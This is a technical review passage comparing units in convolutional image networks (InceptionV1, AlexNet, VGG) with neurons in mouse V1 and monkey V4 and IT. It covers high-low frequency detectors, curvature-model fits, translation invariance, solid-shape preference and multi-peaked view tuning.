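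The constant *b* affects how narrow the peak is. If *b* is zero, the activation at 45° is three-quarters of the maximum. If *b* is −4*d*, the activation at 45° is 2*d*, half the maximum of 4*d*. Increasing the ratio between the frequencies should increase *d*, so if *b* is fixed at a negative value, the unit should respond over a wider range of orientations.

A single texture over the whole image makes *H* − *L* the same everywhere, so the positive and negative weights cancel. This simplified unit wouldn't respond to a full-field grating at any frequency or orientation, so a standard grating sweep would have missed it.

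Unit 181 in conv2d2 does not fit this account. Its weights to unit 3a:70 resemble those of the high-frequency group, although it already responds to a contrast between textures and its weights to 3a might have been expected to preserve the direction of that contrast. The high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may be why only those colours appear on the high-frequency side of the feature visualisations. A sweep over the colour of each texture could measure this preference.

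In layer 3b, the high-low units mainly contribute to units that detect object boundaries. Of the twenty 3b units with the strongest overall weights from them, eight detect some kind of boundary. These eight often respond regardless of which side has the finer texture. Unit 3b:345, for example, detects vertical boundaries and receives strong excitation from high-low units for both left-to-right and right-to-left changes. Some weights from high-low units are negative, because a change in texture across a region that should be continuous is evidence against a single object there.

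### Similar units in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. Each is a single unit, not a combination chosen to imitate one in InceptionV1. Their relative depth (layer index divided by number of layers) is about 29 per cent in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, and about 33 per cent in InceptionV4, as in InceptionV1. AlexNet trained on photographs of places also has candidate units for three directions.

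The team identified the units from feature visualisations and then factored their incoming weights, without using a sweep for either step. The factoring again gave a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor in nearly opposite arrangements. The factors were similar in networks without InceptionV1's compression step, so that step can't be the only reason for them. However, the comparison of units lists InceptionV4, while the factor analysis lists InceptionV3 in its place, so the reported evidence for InceptionV4 is only visual.

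The team says each network's units cover all 360°, but without sweeps it is hard to tell how evenly they do so or how large a frequency difference they need. Running both sweeps on the other networks would take little extra work because the images already exist. The similar depths suggest a general rule, but four networks and such a coarse measure of depth aren't enough to establish one.

### Two-part receptive fields in mouse V1

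Entezari and Bair (2019) had earlier described units they called blur-contrast boundary units, and predicted that the visual cortex might contain similar ones. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, published in February 2026, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported a possible example in mouse V1, neurons whose receptive fields have two parts with different properties. The University of Göttingen issued a press release, *How mice see* (2026), on 9 March.

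The experimenters showed 5,100 greyscale photographs to awake mice while recording from thousands of V1 neurons. They trained convolutional networks on these recordings to serve as a digital twin. For photographs not used in training, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, adjusted for noise in the recordings.

For each neuron, they first optimised a single image to produce the strongest predicted response. From it they derived a set of 20 images that were as different from each other as possible but still excited the neuron. The optimisation minimised

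(1/20) Σ max(0.85 − *r*ᵢ/*r*₀, 0) − λ min *d*(*I*ᵢ, *I*ⱼ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the predicted response to image *I*ᵢ, and *r*₀ is the response to the best single image. The first term penalises any image whose predicted response falls below 85 per cent of *r*₀. The second increases the distance between the two images that are closest in pixel values, and λ sets the balance between the terms. The resulting images differ in ways that have little effect on the neuron's response.

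For many neurons, one part of the receptive field contained the same pattern in all 20 images, while the other contained what looked like different pieces of one texture. Ding and colleagues tested this description by constructing new images. They copied the fixed part from the best single image and filled the variable part with randomly placed crops of a texture optimised for that neuron. They then showed these images and several controls to living mice while recording from the same neurons.

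| Image shown | Average response | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 20 varied images | 75% | best single image |
| Fixed part plus texture crops | 86% | 20 varied images |
| Texture crops over the whole field | 31% | 20 varied images |
| Best image with the fixed part masked | 74% | best single image |
| Best image with the variable part masked | 33% | best single image |
| Random natural pattern in the fixed part | 55% | fixed part plus texture crops |
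| Another neuron's texture in the variable part | 74% | fixed part plus texture crops |

The drop to 31 per cent shows that most of these neurons don't tolerate shifts across their whole receptive field. A wrong pattern in the fixed part seems to reduce the response more than masking that part does. If we multiply down the table, a wrong pattern leaves about 35 per cent of the response to the best image (0.75 × 0.86 × 0.55), compared with 74 per cent for masking. Wrong patterns may therefore suppress the neuron. The calculation is rough because it combines averages from different sets of neurons and because the masks didn't completely hide the fixed part.

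In nine of the fourteen mice used for the main experiments, the experimenters chose neurons with relatively high tolerance for variation. They reported similar findings for neurons chosen at random from those with reliable, well-predicted responses. The diversity of the 20 images varied continuously from neuron to neuron, so the press release's phrase "newly discovered nerve cells" suggests a more distinct class than the measurements show.

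### How close is the resemblance?

The link with high-low frequency detectors is that the variable part usually has a higher spatial frequency than the fixed part. Its median frequency was higher in about 77 per cent of neurons and lower in about 5 per cent. When Ding and colleagues put crops of natural photographs into one part at a time, the predicted response tended to rise with finer crops in the variable part and coarser crops in the fixed part. The median correlations with frequency were weak, at 0.09 for the variable part and −0.14 for the fixed part, so frequency alone explains little of how these neurons respond to natural patterns.

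The closest equivalent to the InceptionV1 sweep used photographs of birds. The experimenters replaced the bird and its background with gratings, keeping the bird's outline as the border. The two gratings differed in frequency in one group of images, in orientation in another, and in both in a third. A fourth group had one grating throughout. High frequency meant one cycle every 6° to 16° of the visual field, and low frequency meant one every 16° to 58°. The experimenters based these ranges on gratings that suited mouse neurons.

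For 99.1 per cent of neurons, the image with the highest predicted response contained a border. Three of the four image groups had borders, so a random choice would have given up to 75 per cent. Simulated simple and complex cells, the classical V1 types that respond to oriented edges, mostly preferred a single grating. In the best image, the two sides differed in frequency for 77.5 per cent of neurons and in orientation for 59.9 per cent. A random choice among images with borders would give 67 per cent for each, which suggests a moderate preference for frequency borders. Experiments in living mice confirmed that the two-part images excite the neurons, but the grating borders were tested only in the digital twin.

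Ding and colleagues say the neurons' properties closely parallel those of high-low frequency detectors. Both combine a finer side with a coarser one and could help separate an object from its background. But the factors in InceptionV1 respond to high or low frequency fairly generally, whereas the mouse neurons' responses also depend on the particular pattern in the fixed part and texture in the variable part. It is also unclear whether the neurons form a family of rotated copies.

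The mechanism is also less certain in the mouse than in InceptionV1, where the weights show how fine and coarse inputs combine. Ding and colleagues used a separate dataset that maps connections between recorded neurons. Neurons tended to be more tolerant of variation than the neurons that supplied their input, by 0.16 on a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. For nearby pairs without a connection, the difference was 0.14. The slightly larger difference between connected neurons fits the idea that tolerance builds up from one neuron to the next, but it doesn't identify separate high-frequency and low-frequency inputs.

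Applying each method to the other system would allow a more direct comparison. Running the paired-texture sweep on the mouse neurons, first in the digital twin and then in living animals, would show whether they have a preferred direction that holds across frequency ratios. Generating 20 varied images for each high-low unit would show whether its fine side tolerates shifts that its coarse side does not.

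## Closed shapes and boundary curvature in AlexNet

A closed shape, unlike a drawn arc or a paired texture, has an inside and an outside, so each piece of its outline either bulges outwards or bends inwards and lies in some direction from the shape's centre. Pasupathy and Connor found in 2001 that many neurons in monkey V4 prefer a particular kind of curve at a particular place on the outline, such as a sharp point on the left. Pospisil and colleagues looked for the same preference in single units of AlexNet. They had the shapes and recordings from the 2001 experiment, so they could run the same analysis on both units and neurons.

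### The curvature model

The set contains 51 shapes at up to eight rotations each. Shapes that look the same at several rotations need fewer images, and a circle needs only one, so the total is 362 images instead of 408.

Unlike the arcs, these shapes don't form a grid of two parameters, so one can't simply plot the responses as a heat map. The angular position and curvature (APC) model, which Pasupathy and Connor introduced for V4, supplies two axes. It describes shape *i* as a list of elements along its outline. Element *j* has a curvature *c*ᵢⱼ, which runs from −1 for a sharp concavity to +1 for a sharp convexity. It also has an angular position *a*ᵢⱼ, the direction in which it lies from the shape's centre, with 0° on the right and 90° at the top. The predicted response is

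*R*ᵢ = *k* · maxⱼ { exp[−(*c*ᵢⱼ − *C*)² / 2σ²] · exp[−(*a*ᵢⱼ − *A*)² / 2τ²] }

The first factor is a bell curve around the preferred curvature *C*, with width σ. The second is a bell curve around the preferred angular position *A*, with width τ and the difference in angle measured the shorter way round the circle. The constant *k* scales the result to the unit's range of responses. Because the formula takes a maximum, only the element of the outline that best matches both preferences determines the response.

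Pospisil and colleagues tried 16 values for each of *C*, σ, *A* and τ, within the ranges found in V4 neurons, for a total of 65,536 combinations. For each unit, they kept the combination whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses to the 362 images. The narrowest τ they allowed was 23°, about as fine as the stimuli can support, since the rotations of a shape are 45° apart.

The fit for unit 113 of the second convolutional layer (Conv2-113) has *C* = 0.9, σ = 0.39, *A* = 134° and τ = 22°. Suppose a teardrop has a sharp point (*c* = 1) at 135°, towards the upper left. The curvature factor is exp(−0.1² / (2 × 0.39²)), or 0.97, and the position factor is almost exactly 1, so the predicted response is 0.97*k*. Turning the teardrop by 45° moves the point to the top, 44° from the preferred position. The position factor falls to exp(−2), or 0.135, and the response falls to 0.13*k*.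 A shape with only a gentle bulge (*c* = 0.2) at 135° would give 0.20*k*. A shape with both the sharp point at the top and the gentle bulge at 135° would also give 0.20*k*, because the model takes the larger value, not the sum.

For this unit, the correlation between predicted and actual responses is 0.76, so the model accounts for 58 per cent of the variance across the shapes. These and the other single-unit values below come from the paper's table of example units. The main text gives the correlation as 0.78, and there are similar small differences for other units.

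### Fits across the layers

Some units responded to too few shapes for a useful fit. Across all layers, 13 per cent responded to none of the images and 7 per cent to exactly one. The model can fit a unit that responds to one image by making its bell curves very narrow, but this reveals little about curvature. Pospisil and colleagues therefore computed each unit's kurtosis, the average fourth power of how far its responses lie from their mean, measured in standard deviations. They kept only units whose kurtosis was within the range of the V4 neurons, 2.9 to 42. A unit that responds to only one of the 362 images has a kurtosis of 360. A unit that responds equally strongly to some images and not at all to the rest must respond to at least nine to have a kurtosis below 42.

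Fits were poor in the first layer because the shapes extended beyond its small receptive fields. From the second layer onwards, fits improved only modestly with depth. The median correlation in these layers was somewhat higher than the V4 neurons' median of 0.48. But trial-to-trial variability lowers the neurons' correlation with any model, and after correcting for it, Pospisil and colleagues estimated a higher median for V4 than for any layer of the network. The best fits were similar, at 0.80 for a neuron and 0.78 for a unit.

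A flexible model might fit any set of 362 responses fairly well. To check this, Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the images and fitted the model again. They report that 99 per cent of the shuffled units had correlations below 0.07, while 99 per cent of the original units had correlations above it. A threshold of 0.07 seems too low for the shuffled units. The correlation between 362 shuffled responses and any fixed prediction has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√361, or 0.053. About 9 per cent of units should therefore exceed 0.07 without any fitting, and choosing the best of 65,536 predictions would raise the correlations further. The 0.07 may be a squared correlation, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of 0.26. Even then, the model would fit the shuffled units far worse than the example units, so the conclusion that it can't fit arbitrary responses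 is probably correct.

Random weights are a stricter control, since an untrained network still responds similarly to similar shapes. In AlexNet with random weights, about 14 per cent of units had correlations above 0.5, and none matched the highest correlations in the trained network. The medians suggest that roughly half the units in the trained network exceed 0.5. The architecture and the shapes can therefore produce moderately good fits without learning, but not the best ones.

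### Moving the shapes

V4 neurons also tend to keep their shape preferences when a shape moves within the receptive field. One neuron's responses to 56 shapes at the centre had a correlation of 0.97 with its responses to the same shapes a sixth of the receptive field's width away. Its responses were weaker at the second position, but the order of its preferences was almost the same. Pospisil and colleagues tested AlexNet units for the same property by moving the whole set of shapes sideways to 51 positions.

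They summarised the results with a measure of translation invariance, TI. Let **p**ᵢ be the list of a unit's responses to all the shapes at position *i*. Then

TI = Σ cov(**p**ᵢ, **p**ⱼ) / Σ sd(**p**ᵢ) sd(**p**ⱼ)

Both sums run over all pairs of different positions, cov is the covariance and sd is the standard deviation. With only two positions, TI is the ordinary correlation coefficient. TI is 1 if the unit has the same relative preferences at every position, even if its responses weaken towards the edge of its receptive field, and 0 if its preferences at different positions are unrelated.

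With more than two positions, TI differs from the average correlation because it gives more weight to positions where the responses vary strongly. Suppose a unit's responses have a standard deviation of 10 at two positions and 1 at a third, near the edge. The responses at the first two positions have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0 with those at the third. The average correlation is 0.3, but TI is 90 / (100 + 10 + 10), or 0.75. This weighting is sensible because the weak responses at the edge matter little to the layers that receive the unit's output.

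For comparison, Pospisil and colleagues used recordings from 39 other V4 neurons, which El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy published in 2016. Only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers (Conv5 and the fully connected layers FC6, FC7 and FC8) had median TI values near or above the V4 median. TI therefore rose much more with depth than the quality of the curvature fits. Since the two V4 datasets contain different neurons, we can't tell from them how often a single neuron scores highly on both measures.

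In the untrained network, units in the fully connected layers very rarely reached the median TI of the same layers after training. Convolution ensures only that when a shape moves, the response moves to another copy of the unit, so any single copy can still change its order of preference among shapes.

### A good fit with the wrong description

Conv2-113, the unit in the worked example, has one of the best curvature fits in the network. As mentioned earlier, it also responds to lines at one orientation, and these lines run along the sides of its preferred shapes. Someone who had seen only its responses to centred shapes would probably have called it a detector for corners at the upper left of objects.

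Moving the shapes 13 pixels to the left changed which ones the unit responded to strongly. The overall strength of its responses was still 87 per cent of its maximum, but their correlation with the responses to centred shapes was near zero.

Its TI of 0.70 seems high for such a unit, but TI covers only positions where every shape lies entirely within the receptive field. Units in this layer have a receptive field 51 pixels wide, so a 32-pixel shape can move only about 9 pixels either way from the centre, and TI excludes the 13-pixel shift. Deeper units have larger receptive fields, so their TI can cover larger shifts. A TI of 0.70 is therefore easier to achieve in Conv2 than in Conv5, and the full curve of correlation against position is worth examining alongside the TI.

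To see how the most V4-like units respond to photographs, Pospisil and colleagues selected the ten units in each layer from Conv2 to FC8 that scored closest to perfect on both measures. They ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each unit responded and used deconvolution, a method that traces a response back through the connections that contributed most to it, to show which parts of the photograph were responsible. Textures roughly perpendicular to the lines that unit Conv2-113 prefers suppress it most. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2017) had compared Conv2's weights to cross-orientation suppression, a property of V1 neurons, in an earlier conference abstract, *Evaluating and Interpreting a Convolutional Neural Net as a Model of V4*. The unit may therefore have more in common with V1 than with V4.

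Orientation alone can't explain the fit, however. Turning a shape by 180° leaves its contours at the same orientations, yet the unit prefers points at the upper left to points at the lower right. One likely reason is that when a shape tapers towards the upper left, its two long sides meet in the upper-left part of the receptive field, and turning the shape moves that meeting point to the lower right. A line filter slightly off centre would respond to the original shape but not the turned one. Its preferences would also change as soon as the shapes moved, as those of Conv2-113 did.

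FC7-3591 has a similar curvature fit, with a correlation of 0.78, but its TI is 0.89. On the two measures together, it was the most V4-like unit in the network. It prefers a shallow concavity near the top of the shape, and the photographs that activate it most show starfish and upright, rabbit-like ears. Both have gaps between points, which broadly agrees with the fit. The table compares these two units with four others.

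| Unit | Fit (*r*) | *C* | σ | *A* | τ | TI | Strongest photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2-113 | 0.76 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 134° | 22° | 0.70 | Lines at one orientation |
| Conv3-156 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 337° | 171° | 0.79 | Lower edges of light objects, often dog paws |
| Conv4-203 | 0.71 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 292° | 171° | 0.77 | Vehicle wheels |
| Conv5-144 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 89° | 30° | 0.89 | Wolf ears and steeples |
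| FC7-3591 | 0.78 | −0.1 | 0.16 | 112° | 44° | 0.89 | Starfish and upright ears |
| FC8-722 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 112° | 130° | 0.93 | Ping-pong balls |

Conv5-144 has the lowest correlation in the table, but its fit gives perhaps the most accurate description. The model puts its preference at a sharp point facing straight up, and the photographs show exactly that. Ranking the units by correlation alone would put Conv2-113 well above it.

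The fit for Conv3-156 is misleading in another way. Its τ of 171° is the largest value allowed, and at that width an element on the opposite side of the shape still produces 57 per cent of the maximum response. The fitted model is therefore nearly insensitive to position, whereas the photographs show that the unit clearly prefers lower edges. Conv3-20, a unit in the same layer that prefers the upper edges of bright things such as flames, has the same *C*, σ and τ. Both units have a σ of 0.01, the smallest value allowed, so an element with a curvature of 0.55 instead of 0.5 would produce almost no response. A fit this narrow may depend on a few shapes that happen to contain the right value. A very large τ does make sense for a wheel detector such as Conv4-203, because a circle has the same curvature all the way round.

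Pospisil and colleagues concluded that units in Conv3 to Conv5 are the best candidates for V4-like shape tuning, because these units' preferred photographs most often contained object boundaries. They judged this qualitatively from ten selected units per layer and didn't measure how often boundaries produce the units' responses in general.

The drawings also left an ambiguity in all the layers, because every shape was white on black and the inside was always the bright side. A unit that responds to a curved edge with light on the inner side of the bend will look like a convexity detector, even if it has no information about which side belongs to the object. For a dark object on a light background, the same unit would respond to concavities. Pospisil and colleagues assumed that black shapes on white would have revealed more units that prefer dark objects. Showing every shape both ways would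 also separate a preference for convexity from a preference for brightness on one side.

### Photographs excite the units more than shapes

For the ten selected units in each layer, Pospisil and colleagues divided the strongest response to any photograph by the strongest response to any shape. The ratio averaged about 2 in Conv2 to Conv4, 4 to 5 in FC6 and FC7, and more than 8 in FC8, the layer with one unit for each of the 1,000 object classes.

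Some of this difference comes from the larger number of photographs. The strongest of 50,000 responses will usually exceed the strongest of 362, even if both sets come from the same distribution. For an exponential distribution, the expected maximum of *n* values is about (ln *n* + 0.58) times the mean, or 11.4 times the mean for the photographs and 6.5 times for the shapes, a ratio of about 1.8. The ratio of 2 in the early layers may therefore not reflect any real advantage of photographs. In a comparison of all units with equal numbers of images, the shapes produced as wide a range of responses as photographs in the convolutional layers, but only a third to a half of the range in the fully connected layers. The number of images can't explain the narrower range in the fully connected layers, or a ratio of 8.

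The ratios also exclude a few selected units, mostly in FC6 and FC7, whose strongest response to a shape was negative. The responses are pre-activations, so these units' activations would be zero for every shape in the set. The curvature model can still fit such a unit well, because its pre-activations vary with shape even below zero. But this tuning would not reach the next layer unless something else in the image raised the unit above zero.

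Pospisil and colleagues suggest that deep units respond to a combination of properties, such as shape, texture, colour and background. The shape preferences in FC8 fit the classes. Of the ten units selected there, five preferred rounded tops, including those for ping-pong balls, golf balls and bathing caps. The other five, with units for foxes, a wolf and an impala, preferred a dip between two upward points. A white silhouette with two points therefore has one property of a wolf but lacks others, such as fur, eyes and a snowy background.

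Later work suggests that silhouettes are not always too simple for the output layer. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, optimised closed outlines so that a network would assign them to a chosen class. They described each outline as a sum of waves with frequencies up to *K* and drew it as a plain shape on black. For the ice bear class, ResNet-50's confidence rose from 1 per cent at *K* = 5 to 99 per cent at *K* = 25. They repeated the optimisation for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in seven networks, including two transformers. With *K* above 20, it succeeded for more than 96 per cent of classes in most networks and about 90 per cent in the Swin Transformer.

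In AlexNet, none of the 362 V4 shapes produced a high probability for any class. The difference from Wang and colleagues' result may be mainly due to the choice of shapes, since they searched for outlines that worked, whereas the V4 set was not designed to resemble ImageNet objects. Some of their outlines are recognisable, such as a fish for the tench class, but the one for golden retriever is fairly abstract. Their search therefore shows that a suitable silhouette can be enough for a high probability, not that the networks normally rely on silhouettes.

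Confidence also differs from activation, because a class's probability depends only on how far its unit's pre-activation exceeds those of the other 999 units. If the others are all equal, a lead of 11.4 gives 99 per cent confidence, whether the pre-activation is high or low. A silhouette could therefore be classified confidently even if its class unit responds much more weakly than it does to a photograph, as long as the competing units respond more weakly still.

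### Predicting the neurons directly

A unit and a neuron can both fit the curvature model but differ in ways the model doesn't capture. Pospisil and colleagues therefore also looked for the AlexNet unit that best predicted each of the 109 V4 neurons. They chose the unit using four-fifths of the shapes, measured its correlation with the neuron on the remaining fifth, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. They did the same with the curvature model.

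The curvature model predicted 56 neurons better, and an AlexNet unit predicted the other 53 better. Only 21 of the differences were statistically significant, 11 favouring the model and 10 favouring a unit. Pospisil and colleagues then tested whether the model and the units explained the same part of the neurons' responses. They subtracted the curvature model's best prediction from each neuron's responses and fitted units to the remainder. The median correlation was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for the curvature model on the original responses. They concluded that the units and the model mostly capture the same features. The remaining correlation suggests that AlexNet units also capture something about some neurons that a single preferred curve doesn't.

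This test used only centred shapes, so a unit could score well even if it lost its preferences when a shape moved. Pospisil and colleagues had noted in the 2017 abstract that even second-layer units could predict the responses of V4 neurons well. As Conv2-113 shows, a unit in that layer can match a neuron on centred shapes for reasons that have little to do with curved boundaries.

The curvature model may be too simple for V4. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2021), in *Learning a model of shape selectivity in V4 cells*, fitted the same 109 neurons with a model in which many parts of an outline can excite or suppress the response. They built its earlier stages by hand to represent edges, curvature and which side of an edge is the inside, and learned only the final weights from the recordings. The median correlation on held-out shapes was 0.60, and allowing only excitatory weights made the predictions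 worse. If V4 neurons combine several parts of an outline like this, a good fit to one preferred curve describes only some of a neuron's tuning, and perhaps only some of an AlexNet unit's.

Mehrani and Tsotsos also report that AlexNet units fit V4 neurons worse than most other models do, but it is unclear which numbers they used. They describe them as values for 100 random units from Conv2 and FC7. The AlexNet paper's values for those units are correlations with the curvature model, not with V4 neurons. Elsewhere, they cite the plot that does compare AlexNet with the neurons. Their ranking of AlexNet is reliable only if they took the values from that plot.

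### Was the result predictable?

The journal eLife published the reviewers' comments alongside the AlexNet paper. The reviewers considered the analysis sound but questioned whether it added much. They thought it unsurprising that brains and image classifiers both contain units sensitive to curved borders, because both adapt to natural images and borders matter for recognising objects. They found position invariance equally unsurprising, because convolutional networks are built to have it.

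In reply, Pospisil and colleagues pointed out how different the two systems are. The monkeys grew up in an animal colony and had probably never seen most of AlexNet's 1,000 kinds of object. AlexNet had never handled an object or received any information about where objects' boundaries lie. There was also no agreed account of what V4 neurons do, so nobody could have confidently predicted that single units would show a particular kind of V4 tuning. Pospisil and colleagues argued that if they had found no match, people could have called that unsurprising too, given the same differences. They also stressed that the match was limited: many units fit the curvature model, fewer were also translation invariant, and only a minority still looked V4-like once photographs and response strength were taken into account.

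The untrained network is strong evidence for their position on invariance, and a later study of whole networks supports it. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained networks to recognise small items at the left edge of a larger image, then tested the same items across the whole image. AlexNet and VGG16 performed at chance on average over the whole image when they started from random weights. Networks first trained on ImageNet did better in every case, although the items looked nothing like ImageNet photographs. Biscione and Bowers suspected that networks learn to recognise items at new positions from the random cropping in ImageNet training, which shows objects at many positions.

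One of their networks, DenseNet-121, performed well at new positions on most of the datasets even without ImageNet training, so some architectures can provide a good deal of invariance to position. The experiment measured classification accuracy, which could stay high even if many individual units changed their preferences as an item moved.

The reviewers' argument about border sensitivity is stronger. A unit that responds to oriented lines will respond to many borders, and with enough shapes it can produce an excellent curvature fit, as Conv2-113 did. Finding border sensitivity somewhere in a trained network is therefore weak evidence for a V4-like code. But some single units, such as Conv5-144, prefer a specific boundary feature, tolerate changes in its position, and respond to the same feature in photographs, which is less predictable.

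### Later work on newer networks

Researchers still use AlexNet as a model of V4. In *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models*, Chen, Srinath and Connor (2025) traced how the shape preferences of units in AlexNet's third layer arise from the first two layers. From this, they predicted that V4 neurons tuned to flat shapes should depend more on colour contrast than those tuned to solid shapes, and they had begun testing this in V4.

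*Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fu, 2023), a master's thesis from Bair's laboratory, used bars to locate the receptive fields of units in AlexNet and two later networks, VGG16 and ResNet18. The method became unreliable beyond the early to middle layers, where bars excited the units less than photographs did. The weaker response to simple stimuli is therefore not limited to AlexNet or to the V4 shapes. It also matters when preparing a sweep, because an experimenter who misjudges a unit's receptive field may put the shapes in the wrong place.

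More natural outlines may narrow the difference. Wube, Majaj and Oleskiw (2026), in *Natural shape features facilitate object representation in cortical area V4*, compared silhouettes of natural objects with synthetic shapes that lacked some of their local or global features. A linear classifier using the joint activity at 96 electrodes in one monkey's V4 identified natural shapes twice as accurately as synthetic ones without natural features. Intermediate layers of AlexNet and VGG showed a smaller advantage for natural shapes. In ConvNeXT, a newer network, natural local features raised accuracy by 43.5 per cent and natural global features by 63.1 per cent. ConvNeXT is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, though Wube and colleagues call it a transformer.

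These are early results from a conference abstract, and they measure what a classifier can decode from many units together, not how single units are tuned. If they hold up, the V4 shape set may underestimate shape selectivity more in newer networks than in AlexNet. One could test this by repeating the curvature fits and position shifts on single ConvNeXT units, using natural silhouettes alongside the original 51 shapes.

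## Rendered solid shapes and rotated objects

The V4 shapes were flat silhouettes, so nothing inside the outline could vary. A renderer, which is a program that computes an image from a three-dimensional model, lets the experimenter set the viewpoint, the lighting, the surface material and texture, and the depth of each part. But changing one of these settings usually changes several properties of the image.

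When a matte cube is lit by a lamp beside a distant camera, turning it by an angle θ from face-on makes its outline cos θ + sin θ times as wide. The front face's brightness is proportional to cos θ, and a second face comes into view with brightness proportional to sin θ. At 30°, the outline is 37 per cent wider, the front face is 13 per cent darker, and a new vertical edge is visible where the faces meet. At 45°, the two faces are equally bright, so this edge disappears. A unit that responds to the edge could therefore have two peaks in every quarter turn, or eight in a full turn. Its tuning curve over viewpoint wouldn't show whether the outline, the shading or the edge caused the peaks.

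Two sweeps can separate these causes. In the first, the camera circles the cube while the cube and lamp stay still, so the outline changes but each matte face keeps its brightness. In the second, the cube turns under a fixed lamp and camera, so both the outline and the brightness change. Any difference between the two response curves must come from the shading.

### Solid and flat versions of one shape

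In *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*, Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021) tested whether V4 neurons respond to solid shape. Physiologists had previously found such responses only in the front part of IT, at the end of the object pathway. The stimuli were smooth, branching bodies with two to four limbs. To make a flat version, they rendered the same model from the same viewpoint with the lighting switched off, which left a uniform silhouette with the same outline. Each body they tested this way appeared in four versions: solid and matte, solid and polished, flat and bright, and flat and dark.

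The limbs have too many parameters for a full grid. Srinath and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which shows random shapes, alters those that produce strong responses, and repeats the process over several generations. They rendered the best solid shapes from each generation in all four versions and scored each neuron's solid preference (SP):

SP = (Σ *s*ᵢ − Σ *p*ᵢ) / max(Σ *s*ᵢ, Σ *p*ᵢ)

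Here *s*ᵢ is the response to the solid version of shape *i*, using whichever surface gave stronger responses on average, and *p*ᵢ is the response to the flat version, chosen in the same way. The score is 1 for a neuron that responds only to solid shapes, −1 for one that responds only to flat shapes, and 0 for one with no preference. One example neuron scored 0.57, so its responses to solid shapes were 2.3 times as strong as its responses to flat ones.

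In V4, 94 of 143 neurons (66 per cent) had a positive score, meaning they preferred solid shapes. For AlexNet, Srinath and colleagues ran a longer version of the search on the third layer, with 20 generations and shapes that also varied in size and position. Of the layer's 384 channels, 376 responded to enough shapes to analyse. Their average score was 0.15, and a unit with that score responds about 18 per cent more strongly to solid shapes. The reported significance test implies a standard deviation of at most about 0.29. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 70 per cent of the units would prefer solid shapes, close to the share in V4. Units varied widely, and one responded almost exclusively to solid versions.

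The search favours solid shapes because the algorithm selected shapes for their responses when solid, then compared them with flat versions that it had never optimised. Srinath and colleagues point out that solid and flat responses were highly correlated for most V4 neurons, so a search in either form should find similar shapes. They also found a similar mix of preferences in V4 with a fixed set of L-shaped and C-shaped bodies, which were not selected for their responses. The bias could be larger in AlexNet, where the search ran for more generations. Repeating the search with the lighting switched off could measure the bias, since the same kinds of body would then evolve according to their flat responses.

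A solid preference may also be a response to shading itself. Lighting adds gradual changes in brightness, and a unit might respond to any such gradient whether or not it fits a solid form. In V4, Srinath and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- They varied the brightness of both versions. Eleven solid-preferring neurons still had an average score of 0.26.
- They drew the shapes as random-dot stereograms, in which depth is visible only when the two eyes' images are combined. The average score of eleven solid-preferring neurons was 0.21.
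- They rendered solid shapes as glass and chrome, which have reflections and distortions in place of ordinary shading. Of 25 neurons, 20 still responded more to the shapes that had originally worked best than to those that had worked worst.

The stereograms are the strongest evidence because they contain no shading. The glass and chrome test compared solid shapes with each other, not with flat ones. Srinath and colleagues ran these controls only in V4. AlexNet takes a single image, so it can't use stereograms, but the other two tests would be easy to run on it. Painting each silhouette with a brightness gradient unrelated to its form would test the gradient explanation directly.

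Chen and colleagues, who traced third-layer preferences back to the first two layers, suggest how the preference might arise. They inferred that V4 neurons tuned to solid fragments should be driven almost entirely by filters for brightness contrast at low spatial frequencies. This makes sense because shading on a smooth surface is mostly a slow change in brightness. But a simple gradient detector would draw on the same filters, so this doesn't settle whether the units need a solid form.

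Srinath and colleagues also described each unit's preferences in terms of three-dimensional geometry. They grouped limbs by properties such as position, direction and thickness, and averaged the responses for each combination. For most AlexNet units, the correlation between these averages and the actual responses was above 0.5. But a limb's direction in space largely determines its direction in the image, so this description could also fit a unit tuned only to orientation in the image fairly well. Tilting a limb towards or away from the camera, while keeping its direction in the image fixed, would distinguish the two kinds of tuning.

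### Several preferred views

*Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* compared units in the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 with published recordings from inferotemporal cortex (IT). The stimuli included a rendered bent wire, scooter and human head, each rotated about a vertical axis. Most IT neurons had a single tuning peak, while most network units had several. A minority of IT neurons had two peaks for the wire, at mirror-image views half a turn apart, and a very small minority responded about equally to every view.

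In the last two layers, the peaks were broad. The scooter, which belongs to an ImageNet class, gave results similar to those for the wire, which was unlike anything in the training photographs. The heads produced a closer match to neurons, since some units preferred front views and others responded to both profiles, as some face-selective neurons do. Photographs of a staple, a shoe, a car and a banana, rotated in the image plane, also gave mostly multi-peaked curves in AlexNet's second-to-last layer. This rotation leaves the visible parts and their shading unchanged, so changes in what is visible can't be the only cause of multiple peaks.

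The comparison shows only ten units per plot, chosen because their strongest response exceeded 2, and its objects were similar but not identical to those in the IT experiments. The network's curves were also smoothed before plotting, which usually merges peaks, so the raw curves probably had at least as many peaks.

A single "preferred view" poorly describes a unit that responds strongly to two opposite views. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to a scooter at 40° and with 9.5 at 220°. Reporting only the maximum hides the second peak, and a small change in lighting could move the preferred view by half a turn. Averaging the views as vectors weighted by response doesn't help either, because the two peaks nearly cancel. The whole response curve, or at least the position and height of each peak, is a better description. It still covers only one scooter, and another object may produce peaks at other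 angles.

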